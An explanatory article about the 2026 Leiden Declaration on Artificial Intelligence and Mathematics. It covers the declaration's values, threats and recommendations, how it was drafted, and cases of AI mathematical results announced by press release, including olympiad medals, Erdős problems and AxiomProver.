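# The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (June 2026)

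## What the declaration says

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is an 11-page statement on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematical research. A working group of sixteen researchers published it on 2 June 2026, after a workshop in Leiden in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide body of national mathematical organisations, has endorsed it, and thousands of people have signed it. The working group lists five values of mathematics and five threats to them, and makes recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations and funders, policymakers and AI companies. Most of the argument is about how mathematicians come to accept a result and how two different kinds of software affect that process.

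### How a result becomes accepted

A mathematician who claims a theorem has to supply a proof, a chain of logical steps from what mathematicians already know to the new claim. Almost all proofs are informal, meaning that the author writes in ordinary mathematical prose for readers who know the field and leaves out the steps they can fill in.

The author then usually posts the paper as a preprint, a version made public before any journal has reviewed it. Most preprints go to arXiv, a server where anyone can read almost every modern mathematics paper for free, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. A preprint shows who reached a result first, but not whether the argument is right.

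The next step is peer review, in which a journal editor asks one or more experts, called referees, to judge the paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of refereeing by a psychiatrist, separates five questions that editors bundle together: whether the argument has gaps, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether other people can read and use it, and, indirectly, who should get jobs and prizes. Referees check less than outsiders tend to assume. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines place the primary responsibility for correctness on the author. When Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation, a panel of referees worked on it for years and would say only that they were "99% certain" it was correct.

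Work on a proof continues after publication. *Mathematics in the age of AI*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), describes five stages: someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other experts absorb it and use it in their own work, and finally it enters the textbooks, often in a different form. Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and the most valuable.

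A journal's approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for mathematicians to accept a proof, as two cases in Fukui's history show. Grigori Perelman posted three preprints in 2002 and 2003 that proved the Poincaré conjecture, and never submitted them to a journal. Mathematicians accepted the proof after several teams checked it and filled in the details in long written accounts. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture appeared in a refereed journal in 2021, but the mathematical community has still not accepted it.

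### Language models and proof assistants

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers in words, including informal proofs. In *AI in math*, Jim Portegies, the Eindhoven mathematician who convened the working group, explained to the journalist Elcke Vels (2026) why errors in these proofs are hard to see. A language model predicts which word, symbol or formula is likely to come next, so it can produce a manuscript that looks credible throughout but is wrong. Readers feel what Portegies calls "a strong temptation to trust a well-formulated text". His explanation does not imply a limit on how often such a system gets a proof right.

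A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in the program's own formal language. Lean is the most important one here. Formalization is the work of translating definitions, statements and proofs into such a language, and mathematicians call it autoformalization when an AI system does the translating. *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that in Lean, a mathematical statement is a "type", a proof is a program of that type, and checking the proof means checking that the program has that type. A small piece of code called the kernel does this checking. The kernel rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from, so everything around it can be large, complex and faulty without doing harm. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) makes this point about Lean's automation.

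The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that it checks proofs and not statements. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, is a good example. Fukui recounts that an early version of the hypothesis in Lean depended on the value that Lean assigns to the function at s = 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Nobody had chosen that value. If it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false, and a valid proof of its falsehood would have had no bearing on the real one. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current version explicitly excludes s = 1.

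A proof assistant can establish whether an argument has gaps, but only partly whether the argument proves what the paper claims. It cannot establish whether the result matters, whether anyone understands it, or who deserves the credit.

### Five values and five threats

In the preamble, the working group describes colleagues as variously enthusiastic, intimidated, indifferent and worried, and insists that mathematicians have a choice about whether and how to adopt AI. The declaration uses "AI" broadly to cover "symbolic and neural methods", so the term includes proof assistants as well as language models. Two numbered lists of values and threats follow.

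| | Value | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof gives the highest degree of certainty and shows why a conclusion is true. | AI produces plausible arguments with errors that are hard to find, in prose and in formalizations, and this strains the system of review. |
| 2 | Specific authors take credit for results and answer for their correctness. | Models draw on published work without citing it properly, and many depend on data that developers got by exploiting licences or violating copyright. |
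| 3 | Arguments are transparent, and nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand them. | Hiring, funding and recognition may come to reward AI use for its own sake, to the disadvantage of people who lack access or refuse the tools. |
| 4 | Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. | Press releases and blog posts announce results before experts can evaluate them, and overstate the machine's part. |
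| 5 | Mathematicians build up understanding and judgment, and set the direction of their own research. | Researchers may pick questions because AI can handle them, work with companies on unequal terms, and lose understanding of the field. |

The working group states that AI threatens "each of these values" but doesn't specify which threat goes with which value, and some rows match better than others. Row 3 pairs transparency with career incentives, which are different subjects. Their one connection is that a profession in which success depends on access to a company's model conflicts with the principle that nobody should need proprietary equipment to follow a proof. The declaration explicitly lists the loss of transparency and of independent checking under the threat of unreliable arguments.

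The declaration lists formalizations among the sources of unreliable results, even though proof assistants are meant to remove unreliability. Christoph Sorger, the IMU's Secretary General, explains why in his editorial *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which points to the gap between what a system verifies and "what is actually proved" when the definitions are poor. The zeta function at s = 1 nearly produced such a gap.

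The threat to attribution covers two complaints. The scholarly complaint is that a model returns somebody's idea without that person's name, which an author can do something about by searching the literature. The legal complaint is about how developers obtained the text they trained their models on, which no individual author can put right. The recommendations address the two complaints separately.

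The working group describes some problems more confidently than others. It presents missing citations and announcements without papers as already happening "frequently" or "in many cases". The passages on incentives and autonomy are mostly forecasts, worded with "may" and "raises the risk", which makes them harder to test. At least one member of the group considers these issues central. Michael Harris (2026) wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is "to expand human understanding" and that the recommendations all aim to preserve the discipline's autonomy and integrity.

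The declaration adds that these threats often affect students and early-career mathematicians most. Its list ends with threats outside mathematics: warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage. The working group writes that mathematicians who fail to act risk becoming complicit in technologies that threaten "much more than the practice of mathematics".

### The recommendations

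Tao counts twenty-three recommendations: eleven to individual mathematicians, eight to organisations and not-for-profit funders, four to policymakers. The part on companies has no numbered items. Individual mathematicians should:

1. disclose the automated tools behind a paper, proof assistants and other mathematical software included, in a section of its own;
2. make reviewing easier, through disclosure, exact references and, where feasible, formal proofs;
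3. follow the principles of open science as research comes to rely more on data and software;
4. accept that responsibility for correctness and for complete citations rests with the human authors alone;
5. give credit to humans and not to automated systems;
6. make an active effort to find the sources behind a result, and state openly where attribution fails;
7. take part in public debate and support serious science journalism;
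8. stay informed about the new tools, as far as their own research calls for it;
9. welcome newcomers from other disciplines, who should in turn respect the field's values;
10. choose tools with care, and consider smaller or non-proprietary ones even at the price of a delay;
11. evaluate the ethical consequences of their research and, if necessary, withdraw from harmful work.

Nothing in this list expressly requires authors to understand the proof they publish. They must answer for it, which could in principle mean relying on a proof assistant. Tao would go further. His rule of thumb is that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and he regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even after formal verification. The working group comes nearest to this in its advice to organisations, where human descriptions of the central arguments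 figure among the standards that they "might" require. Organisations and funders should:

1. build up expertise, advise their members and prepare for major claims that arrive by unconventional means;
2. take the lead on rules for AI in publishing and reviewing;
3. hold automated results to standards that address their particular risks, such as formal verification or outside review before submission;
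4. protect authors' rights, in part by drafting sample licensing agreements;
5. demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed venues;
6. support public research laboratories that are independent of industry;
7. provide legal help and codes of practice for researchers who collaborate with companies;
8. take the declaration's values into account when they fund joint projects with industry.

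The wording on authors' rights does not settle whether an author who does nothing has agreed to the use of their work as training data. The working group asks that nobody use material for training without consent, and in the same sentence that publishing agreements let authors opt out. Doing nothing counts as refusal if developers need consent, but as agreement if authors have to opt out.

The demand for peer-reviewed venues is also a little less strict than it looks in summary. The working group says press releases and blog posts may support a result but "cannot replace peer-review or community scrutiny". The mention of community scrutiny matters because that is how Perelman's proof won acceptance.

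The declaration's shortest list of recommendations is for policymakers. It recommends that they strengthen legal protections for authors, consult experts (including mathematicians) instead of relying on press releases, regulate the AI industry, and fund public computing infrastructure. The advice on press releases is headed "Don't believe the hype". The website copy of the declaration omits the heading "Protect the rights of authors", so it shows only three of the four headings for policymakers.

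The part on commercial AI is mostly explanation. The working group concedes that mathematicians, who have a recognised voice in academic and public policy, have no comparable role in corporate decisions. Companies nevertheless use mathematics to advertise their products and to train their models. Proof assistants are useful for training because they can check formal proofs without human help, so a developer can generate vast numbers of problems, let a model attempt them, and use the results to train it further. Developers often also assume that a model that gets better at proving theorems will get better at reasoning in general. Some of the resulting general-purpose models are used for the military and surveillance purposes that the working group deplores.

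The working group then makes the modest request that collaborations between mathematicians and industry at least meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and respect the freedom of employees and contributors to speak openly about company policy. Because the request covers only collaborations, it does not directly apply to a company that trains on published papers but works with no mathematicians. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the working group, nonetheless told Scientific American that the call to companies was the most crucial part of the declaration, because companies use the work of mathematicians who never agreed to contribute.

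### No ban, no enforcement, and a date

The working group does not call for a ban on AI in mathematics. Universiteit Leiden's announcement, *Leiden Declaration* (2026), states this explicitly, and Portegies told Vels that he uses AI himself. The declaration comes closest to suggesting abstention in its advice on choosing tools, which invites mathematicians to consider "whether to use them at all".

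No one enforces the Leiden Declaration. Under its *Terms of participation*, signatories publicly support the text but do not promise to follow its recommendations, and the terms set no penalty for ignoring them. Signatories may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. *When mathematicians push back* (McDermott, 2026), from a law firm, classes the declaration as a voluntary code that carries reputational force but that no court will enforce. It also advises the firm's clients that professional norms of this sort often turn into contractual and regulatory ones. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, in its endorsement on the declaration's website, called the recommendations "intentionally modest". They leave journals, societies and universities to write the actual rules.

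The working group states that the declaration reflects AI technologies and mathematical practice as of May 2026, and the organisers have promised not to change it without notice. The field changed considerably over the next six months. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's language model Claude, as seventeen million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Fukui recounts that within a day dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own machines and two Lean organisations had certified both the statement and the proof. No journal was involved, and nobody had yet written out the argument for human readers.

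Fukui concludes that peer review no longer has to check correctness for problems that have an agreed formal statement, but concedes that most mathematics lacks one. If this is right, the declaration's warning about unreliable arguments and its insistence on peer-reviewed venues fit some parts of mathematics less well than they did in May. Fukui's conclusion does not weaken the requests to disclose tools, cite sources and keep a human answerable, because they never depended on an estimate of what AI could do.

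## How the declaration was written

The idea for the declaration came up in a Cambridge pub. Ursula Martin of Oxford, Michael Harris of Columbia and Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden were at a conference in the city, and realised that they would all be going to the same workshop in Leiden in September 2025. They decided to use it to start a document with the wider community. Portegies, who was not yet involved in the project, tells this story in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, on his university's news site. However, Bryna Kra, a member of the working group and a former president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Rényi Institute (2026), a Hungarian centre for mathematical research, that the idea first emerged in a policy discussion group at the workshop. Both accounts can be true, since the three probably arrived with a plan that most of the others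 first heard about in Leiden.

The harder thing to explain is how people who disagreed about AI, and still do, agreed on eleven pages about it.

### A week of disagreement

The workshop, "Mechanization and Mathematical Research", ran from 15 to 19 September 2025 at the Lorentz Center, a venue for scientific meetings at Leiden University. The anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame organised it with Mateja Jamnik, a professor of AI at Cambridge, and the mathematicians Johan Commelin, Lenny Taelman and Akshay Venkatesh. Commelin directs the Mathlib Initiative, named after Lean's shared library of formal proofs. Venkatesh won the Fields Medal in 2018. In 2022, he asked that a symposium in his honour discuss the automation of mathematics instead of his own work, and Ochigame spoke there in response to an essay by Venkatesh. In the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Rodrigo Ochigame*, from February 2026,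 Ochigame recalled people with long careers in mathematics sitting around the coffee table and asking, "What is it that we do?"

The organisers wanted to discuss such questions with outsiders. Their call for participants, *Workshop* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2025), named 23 confirmed guests and offered another 25 to 30 places to applicants, especially junior mathematicians. About 60 people from ten countries came, including computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Two of the confirmed guests worked for AI companies, Thomas Hubert at Google DeepMind and Albert Jiang at Mistral AI. Hubert led the development of AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean.

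Talks took up only part of the week. Participants wrote questions on post-it notes, and each day the organisers sorted the notes into topics for small discussion groups. Ochigame said none of the organisers had run an academic event this way before, and that they had been nervous about it.

The speakers' views differed widely. According to Breman's (2025) day-by-day account, *Workshop “Mechanization and mathematical research”*, Hubert called large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, a proven recipe for superintelligence. Harris argued that mathematics is a living art form that comes from Eros, while computing comes from Thanatos and is frozen into zeros and ones. He then handed round home-made quince paste and asked whether there is still a point in making something you can buy in a shop. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist who later decided not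 to sign the declaration, went through nine scenarios for the next ten years and thought it quite likely that machines would gradually take over one field after another.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College, a leading figure in formalization, described a dystopian future in which machines prove the Riemann hypothesis by themselves. Journal editors replied that they were already living in it, because papers claiming to prove the hypothesis with the help of language models were flooding in. The declaration's first threat, about pressure on the system of review, clearly reflects the editors' complaint. Buzzard's scenario is reflected much less clearly, in the advice that organisations prepare for major results claimed "using unconventional means". Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis, produced with Claude, followed in November 2026.

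The underlying dispute was still unsettled on the last day. Some participants wanted computers to take over the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others thought these parts contained something essential to the craft. Ochigame said the workshop reached no consensus on how the values of mathematics would or should change.

The participants agreed on some practical requests. Breman reports that in the final discussion session they recommended including the Global South, separating the interests of mathematicians from those of companies, emphasising open-source software, working deliberately with politicians on the agenda, and updating software licences. The declaration contains recognisable versions of four of these five recommendations. It does not name the Global South, although the working group mentions researchers without access to the technology.

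The participants also formed a committee to write a declaration, with Portegies, Ochigame and Harris as coordinators. The week ended with a public symposium, "Mathematics in the age of automated proofs", at which Hubert, Venkatesh and the historian Stephanie Dick spoke. Robbert Dijkgraaf, a physicist and former Dutch education minister, chaired the discussion. Venkatesh built his talk around a letter from a student who had asked whether AI was destroying the soul of what mathematicians find interesting.

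### Sixteen authors and a rule of full agreement

Harris announced the project on his blog on 28 October 2025. The working group then met regularly online for the rest of the eight months. According to Harris, sixteen participants started drafting at the end of the workshop, and the published text has sixteen authors. The Rényi Institute's article overstates the participants' role by crediting all of the roughly 60 with formulating the declaration, though Portegies says a large part of them were involved in its development.

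The initiators asked Portegies to guide the drafting. He had started out in the mathematics of data analysis and moved into AI, and he develops software that helps students write proofs, so he was not obviously on either side. He told Cursor that he looked for as much overlap as possible between the viewpoints in the group. For example, someone who thinks AI will transform mathematics for the better and someone who refuses to use it can both want authors to say which tools they used, even though there is no sensible midpoint between their views.

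The group first had to decide what sort of document it was writing. When the declaration came out, Harris wrote on Silicon Reckoner (2026), his blog, that the authors had discussed different options for its scope at length and that this had delayed them. Harris did not list the options, but two of his colleagues have described alternatives that the group dropped:

- **A short statement.** Kra says the authors first had no more than two pages in mind.
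- **A purely descriptive document.** Portegies says in the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Jim Portegies* that he sometimes thought the differences of opinion were too big for recommendations. The group could then have explained how mathematicians use AI and left it there.

The descriptive document would have been much easier to agree on, because people with opposite views of AI can accept the same account of what it does. Recommendations also require them to agree on what to do about it. Portegies says the group overcame this difficulty because its members felt an urgent need for mathematicians to make a statement as a field. Reaching agreement took time, and the group missed its goal of finishing before the tulips bloomed. Some members had signed their emails with pictures of tulips, and the group made the tulip its logo.

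The group went through several versions and sent an early draft to other mathematicians for comment. Ochigame told Gizmodo, in *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, that the group decided to publish only after debating every point in detail and reaching full consensus, and that this "tested everyone's patience". Ochigame told Scientific American that no other writing process had involved so much debate for such a short text.

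This rule gave each of the sixteen people a veto, and the declaration's wording is as loose as one would expect from that. Under the declaration, authors should provide formal proofs only "where feasible and appropriate", and the advice on choosing tools is general enough that both AI enthusiasts and people who avoid AI could accept it without changing their behaviour. The veto may also explain the ambiguity about consent to the use of papers as training data, but none of the sixteen has said so.

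Kra says the declaration is a consensus, not a compromise, and a better document than any member could have written alone. This is convincing for requests such as disclosure and proper citation, which people on both sides had their own reasons to want. It is less convincing for the advice on tools, where the group seems to have agreed on wording more than on what to do. Ochigame gave Universiteit Leiden a more modest description than the one given to Gizmodo, saying that the authors had reached consensus "on the main points".

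All sixteen authors worked at universities: six in the Netherlands, four in Britain, four in the United States, one in Poland and one in Switzerland. Neither Hubert nor Jiang joined them, and no author lists a company as an employer. Only two of the five workshop organisers, Jamnik and Ochigame, were authors. The authors' views of AI varied a great deal, as Harris says, but all of them had already decided that a declaration was worth several months of their time. Their agreement therefore shows that enthusiasts and sceptics inside universities can accept a common text. It is weaker evidence about the profession as a whole, and hardly any evidence about mathematicians at AI companies.

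Martin said the declaration aimed to "frame the conversation about future directions", and Wadham College's *The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is published* (2026) repeats the phrase. Kra said that signatories need not agree with every point. The IMU's endorsement gave the text a standing that its sixteen authors could not have given it alone.

### The earlier codes

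According to Scientific American, the participants modelled their statement on existing documents about open science and data management. The Leiden Declaration itself says only that it "complements" four earlier texts. It also mentions a fifth in its advice on disclosure.

The oldest is the Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists, which a group of Swedish researchers published in 1984. It asks scientists not to aim their work at war or oppression, and to stop research they judge to conflict with the code. The declaration's advice to "withdraw from harmful work" is very close to this, except that the Uppsala Code also asks scientists who stop to state their reasons in public.

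The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment came out of a meeting of cell biologists in 2012. Its main recommendation is not to judge individual researchers by the impact factor of the journals they publish in, a figure based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles. It resembles the Leiden declaration in spirit and form. Researchers drafted both after a conference, divided the recommendations by audience and invited anyone to sign.

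The remaining three are the UNESCO Recommendation on Open Science, the FAIR principles and the Universal Ethical Code for Scientists, a short British code. The UNESCO recommendation, which member states adopted in 2021, calls for publications, data and software that everyone can use. The FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) set out how researchers should store data so that other people and their computers can work with it. The working group asks authors to write their tool disclosures in the spirit of the UNESCO recommendation and the FAIR principles.

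Portegies's reason is that if researchers hide their use of AI, others cannot check or reproduce the steps that led to a result. This argument comes from the experimental sciences and only partly fits mathematics. Readers of a laboratory study need to know how the researchers obtained their data, but they can check a complete proof without knowing who or what found it. Disclosure in mathematics is more useful for other purposes. With it, referees know where to look for the kinds of mistakes that language models make, and readers know that citations may be missing and how much computing the result took.

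### The organisers' paper of March 2026

While the working group was still drafting, the five workshop organisers published a paper of their own. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, went through five themes from the workshop and drew one recommendation from each. They asked mathematicians to:

1. keep new technology rooted in the discipline's own values, and not in the commercial interests of developers;
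2. discuss, together with students, how their relationship to mathematics will change if computers can do much of the daily work of research;
3. revise university curricula to put more weight on posing problems, communicating ideas and criticising arguments;
4. build open-source academic infrastructure that reduces dependence on any single company;
5. develop and maintain a "living statement" of ethical principles.

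The fifth item refers to an early form of the declaration, since the organisers add that a group at the workshop had started work on such a statement. The two texts share authors, a definition of AI and a concern for autonomy, but differ in several ways.

In their paper, the organisers report that some participants wanted formal proofs to have a greater role in research and teaching while others wanted the exact opposite, and they warn against simplistic generalisations about what mathematicians value. Three months later, the working group published a declaration with a numbered list of five values that the authors "take to be" characteristic. Despite that qualification, the declaration is less cautious than the paper, because it asks for signatures and so has to state what people are signing for.

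They also look further ahead. In their second recommendation, they take seriously the possibility that machines will do most well-defined mathematical tasks, and ask what would then count as a discovery. The earlier paper holds up better on this point, because the declaration has no equivalent. The declaration's rule that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans" covers the present but leaves open what happens if no human contributed much.

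The declaration also omits some of the organisers' practical proposals. The working group makes no recommendation on curricula, because it writes from the perspective of research. It does not propose benchmarks owned by the mathematical community, which Commelin and colleagues hoped would counter overstated claims based on narrow sets of tasks. The declaration adds to the organisers' proposals the recommendations to governments, the appeal concerning companies, and the warnings about warfare and surveillance. The organisers had limited themselves to what mathematicians could do, and the only issue outside the discipline that they mentioned was AI's environmental impact.

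The organisers also wanted professional societies to keep adapting the statement, which they compared with the one from the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. The working group instead fixed its text at launch, as the Leiden Declaration's terms of participation explain. Signatories therefore know exactly what they have endorsed, but the text cannot keep up with the technology. Kra said in June 2026 that the group did not expect to revise it for at least another year.

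### Drafting began before the results of 2026

The drafting of the declaration was nearly over by May 2026, when OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. The committee dates from September 2025, Harris announced the project that October, and Breman's report in December gave almost the correct title. Scientific American opened its report on the declaration with OpenAI's result, and Ochigame cited it in the press release, so news coverage could give the impression that mathematicians wrote the declaration in response to it.

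The AI results of early 2026 therefore sharpened the declaration but did not prompt it. Earlier advances had helped bring people to Leiden, since AI systems could already solve most olympiad problems by then. The March paper gives a rough idea of what changed afterwards, though it did not have the same authors. It has one sentence about overstated claims, whereas the declaration lists announcing results through press releases and blog posts as one of the five threats and returns to it in the advice to organisations and governments.

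## Results announced by press release: olympiad medals, Erdős problems and start-ups

The fourth threat described in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* is the announcement of results too early and in exaggerated terms. The declaration attributes the haste to "market timelines" and adds that announcements often come without a paper or the other information an expert would need. These faults can occur separately, since a company can announce a result early and still publish everything an expert needs. They mostly did occur separately in four well-known episodes from 2024 to 2026.

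### Olympiad medals

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced in a blog post that two of its systems had together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. The olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two in combinatorics. Their total of 28 points was one short of a gold medal.

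Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof learned. One network translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Another searched for proofs or disproofs and was trained on every proof that Lean accepted, which helped it solve harder problems. Training continued during the contest on variations of the contest problems that the system generated itself.

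The company also disclosed that people had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. Both facts make the systems compare less favorably with human contestants, who have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Outsiders had good reason to trust the score, because Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the olympiad's rules. But they had only the company's outline of the method until 12 November 2025, when Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) described it in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in Nature. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers acknowledged in the paper that AlphaProof had limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

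The paper appeared more than fifteen months after the announcement and two months after Thomas Hubert spoke at the Leiden workshop. By then Google DeepMind had a better result from a different system, a version of its language model Gemini. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) had announced that system's gold medal in July 2025.

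That gold medal is better evidence of "market timelines" than the silver one. OpenAI published its gold-medal score on a Saturday, two days before Google DeepMind, and got the first headlines. The lead had no scientific value. Both companies' systems scored 35 points out of 42 and solved the same five problems, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out.

The working group also objects to companies that use particular mathematical tasks to measure the general reasoning of their products. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement fits this description fairly well. The company opened with the promise of artificial general intelligence and called the olympiad an "aspirational benchmark" for advanced mathematical reasoning, but conceded in the next paragraph that AI systems still struggled with general mathematics problems.

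### Ten solutions that already existed

Olympiad problems have known answers, so a marker can grade a solution within hours. Erdős problems are harder to judge because Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left questions in so many places that nobody is sure which ones mathematicians have answered. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website that listed 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025. The site marked 685 of them as open, which means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

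That month, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote on social media that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main language model, had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The error lay entirely in the change from "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", which eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces.

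Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". In a reply reported by Fortune (2025), he explained that GPT-5 had found papers he had not known of that solved the problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts, according to The Decoder.

A month later, Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke accurately described the work that Weil had exaggerated. They reported in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems, and partial progress on ten more, in the existing literature. This was useful because mathematicians had wasted a good deal of effort on Erdős problems that somebody had already solved.

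### What a full count looks like

Announcements usually report successes without the number of attempts. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, January 2026), includes that number. The researchers gave an AI system, Aletheia, every problem in a set of 700 that Bloom's site listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, then checks and revises them. An automated check discarded most of the output, and human experts judged the rest.

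| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that reached the human experts | 212 |
| Answers the experts could grade | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the problem as intended | 13 |
| Of those 13, already in the literature | 8 |
| Of those 13, apparently new | 5 |

Fewer than a third of the graded answers were correct, and 50 of the 63 correct ones did not answer the question as intended. The count of new answers is also an upper limit, since older solutions may turn up. Within a week of posting the paper, Feng and colleagues reclassified their answer to problem 935 as a rediscovery, leaving five new answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) credits the study with only four.

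In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and the start-up Harmonic formalized them in Lean. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and known methods were enough to solve it.

Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Their figures date from January 2026, so they are a poor guide to what later models can do. They are more useful as an example of disclosure, because the researchers published their failures even though they worked for a company with an obvious interest in good news. The results appeared in a preprint that no journal had reviewed.

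Bloom has since helped to build a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom complain that individual successes "fall short of a systematic study" of what AI can do. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open for their interest and difficulty, and each AI system had to settle them in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 3%, or about two problems.

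### An amateur's proof of problem 1196

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave Erdős problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. He didn't know the problem's history. "I was just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes," he said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. Price sent the model's answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts. Price posted it on Bloom's website.

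The problem concerns primitive sets, meaning sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes are one example. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved in 2022 that the primes have the highest possible score, about 1.64. Problem 1196 is about sets with only large members. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least x, the highest possible score approaches 1 as x grows. The best earlier bound, also Lichtman's, was about 1.399.

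The new proof uses a random walk from a number down through its divisors. From n, the walk moves to n/q with probability log p / log n, where q divides n and is a power of a prime p. For example, a walk at 12 moves to 6 or to 3 with a probability of about 0.28 each, and to 4 with a probability of about 0.44. Every number on a walk divides the ones before it, so a walk can meet a primitive set at most once.

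The rest of the proof is routine. One can arrange many such walks so that the share passing through each n is close to 1/(n log n), the amount n adds to Erdős's score. The total share that crosses from above x to below it is then about 1. Each walk meets the set at most once, so the set's score cannot be much larger than this total. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) proved in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* that the excess over 1 is at most a constant divided by log x.

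The formula behind these probabilities was familiar in related areas, but nobody had applied it to primitive sets. Alexeev and colleagues write that, in hindsight, much of the earlier work had amounted to always removing a number's largest prime factor, so that 12 could only lead to 4. Terence Tao told Scientific American that the people who had studied the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that it may have been easier than they expected.

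Experts praised the proof's idea more than its writing. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Lichtman also called the proof a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Tao thought the proof was a nice achievement but that its long-term significance was still uncertain.

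The paper, by eight authors including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao, followed in May. They used the method to settle a second conjecture from the same 1960s collaboration, give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem, and prove a corrected version of a conjecture about primitive sets with restricted prime factors. The start-up Math Inc. formalized a version of the main proof in Lean.

The paper's disclosure of AI use is about as complete as the working group could want. It states which model produced the first proof of which theorem, links to the transcript of the original run, lists the remarks that ChatGPT suggested, and specifies what humans contributed to the theorem that combined human and AI work. One of the eight authors, Boris Alexeev, lists OpenAI as an affiliation.

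Price had published through the kind of informal channel that the working group distrusts, and evaluation worked very well. Readers of Bloom's site had the proof itself, so they could check, simplify and extend it in public before any journal was involved. Tao conjectured the existence of a quantity that the first proof only approximated, George Lowther proved that it existed, and Will Sawin and Barreto independently found an exact formula for it.

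### AxiomProver

Start-ups had already begun to announce research results. On 5 February 2026, the Californian company Axiom Math said that its system AxiomProver had proved Fel's conjecture and verified the proof in Lean. The conjecture is about the totals you can make by adding given whole numbers, such as the amounts you can pay with coins of 3 and 5, and, roughly, the ways different combinations give the same total. Axiom's *Proof of Concept* (2026) contrasted the proof with competition mathematics, where solutions tend to be short, and said it revealed an unexpected connection to identities in Ramanujan's Lost Notebook.

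Axiom released the files in *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* with an accompanying paper. The files contain the problem statement and task description that AxiomProver received, along with its Lean translation of the problem and its Lean proof. Anyone with the right version of Lean could check the result as soon as they read about it.

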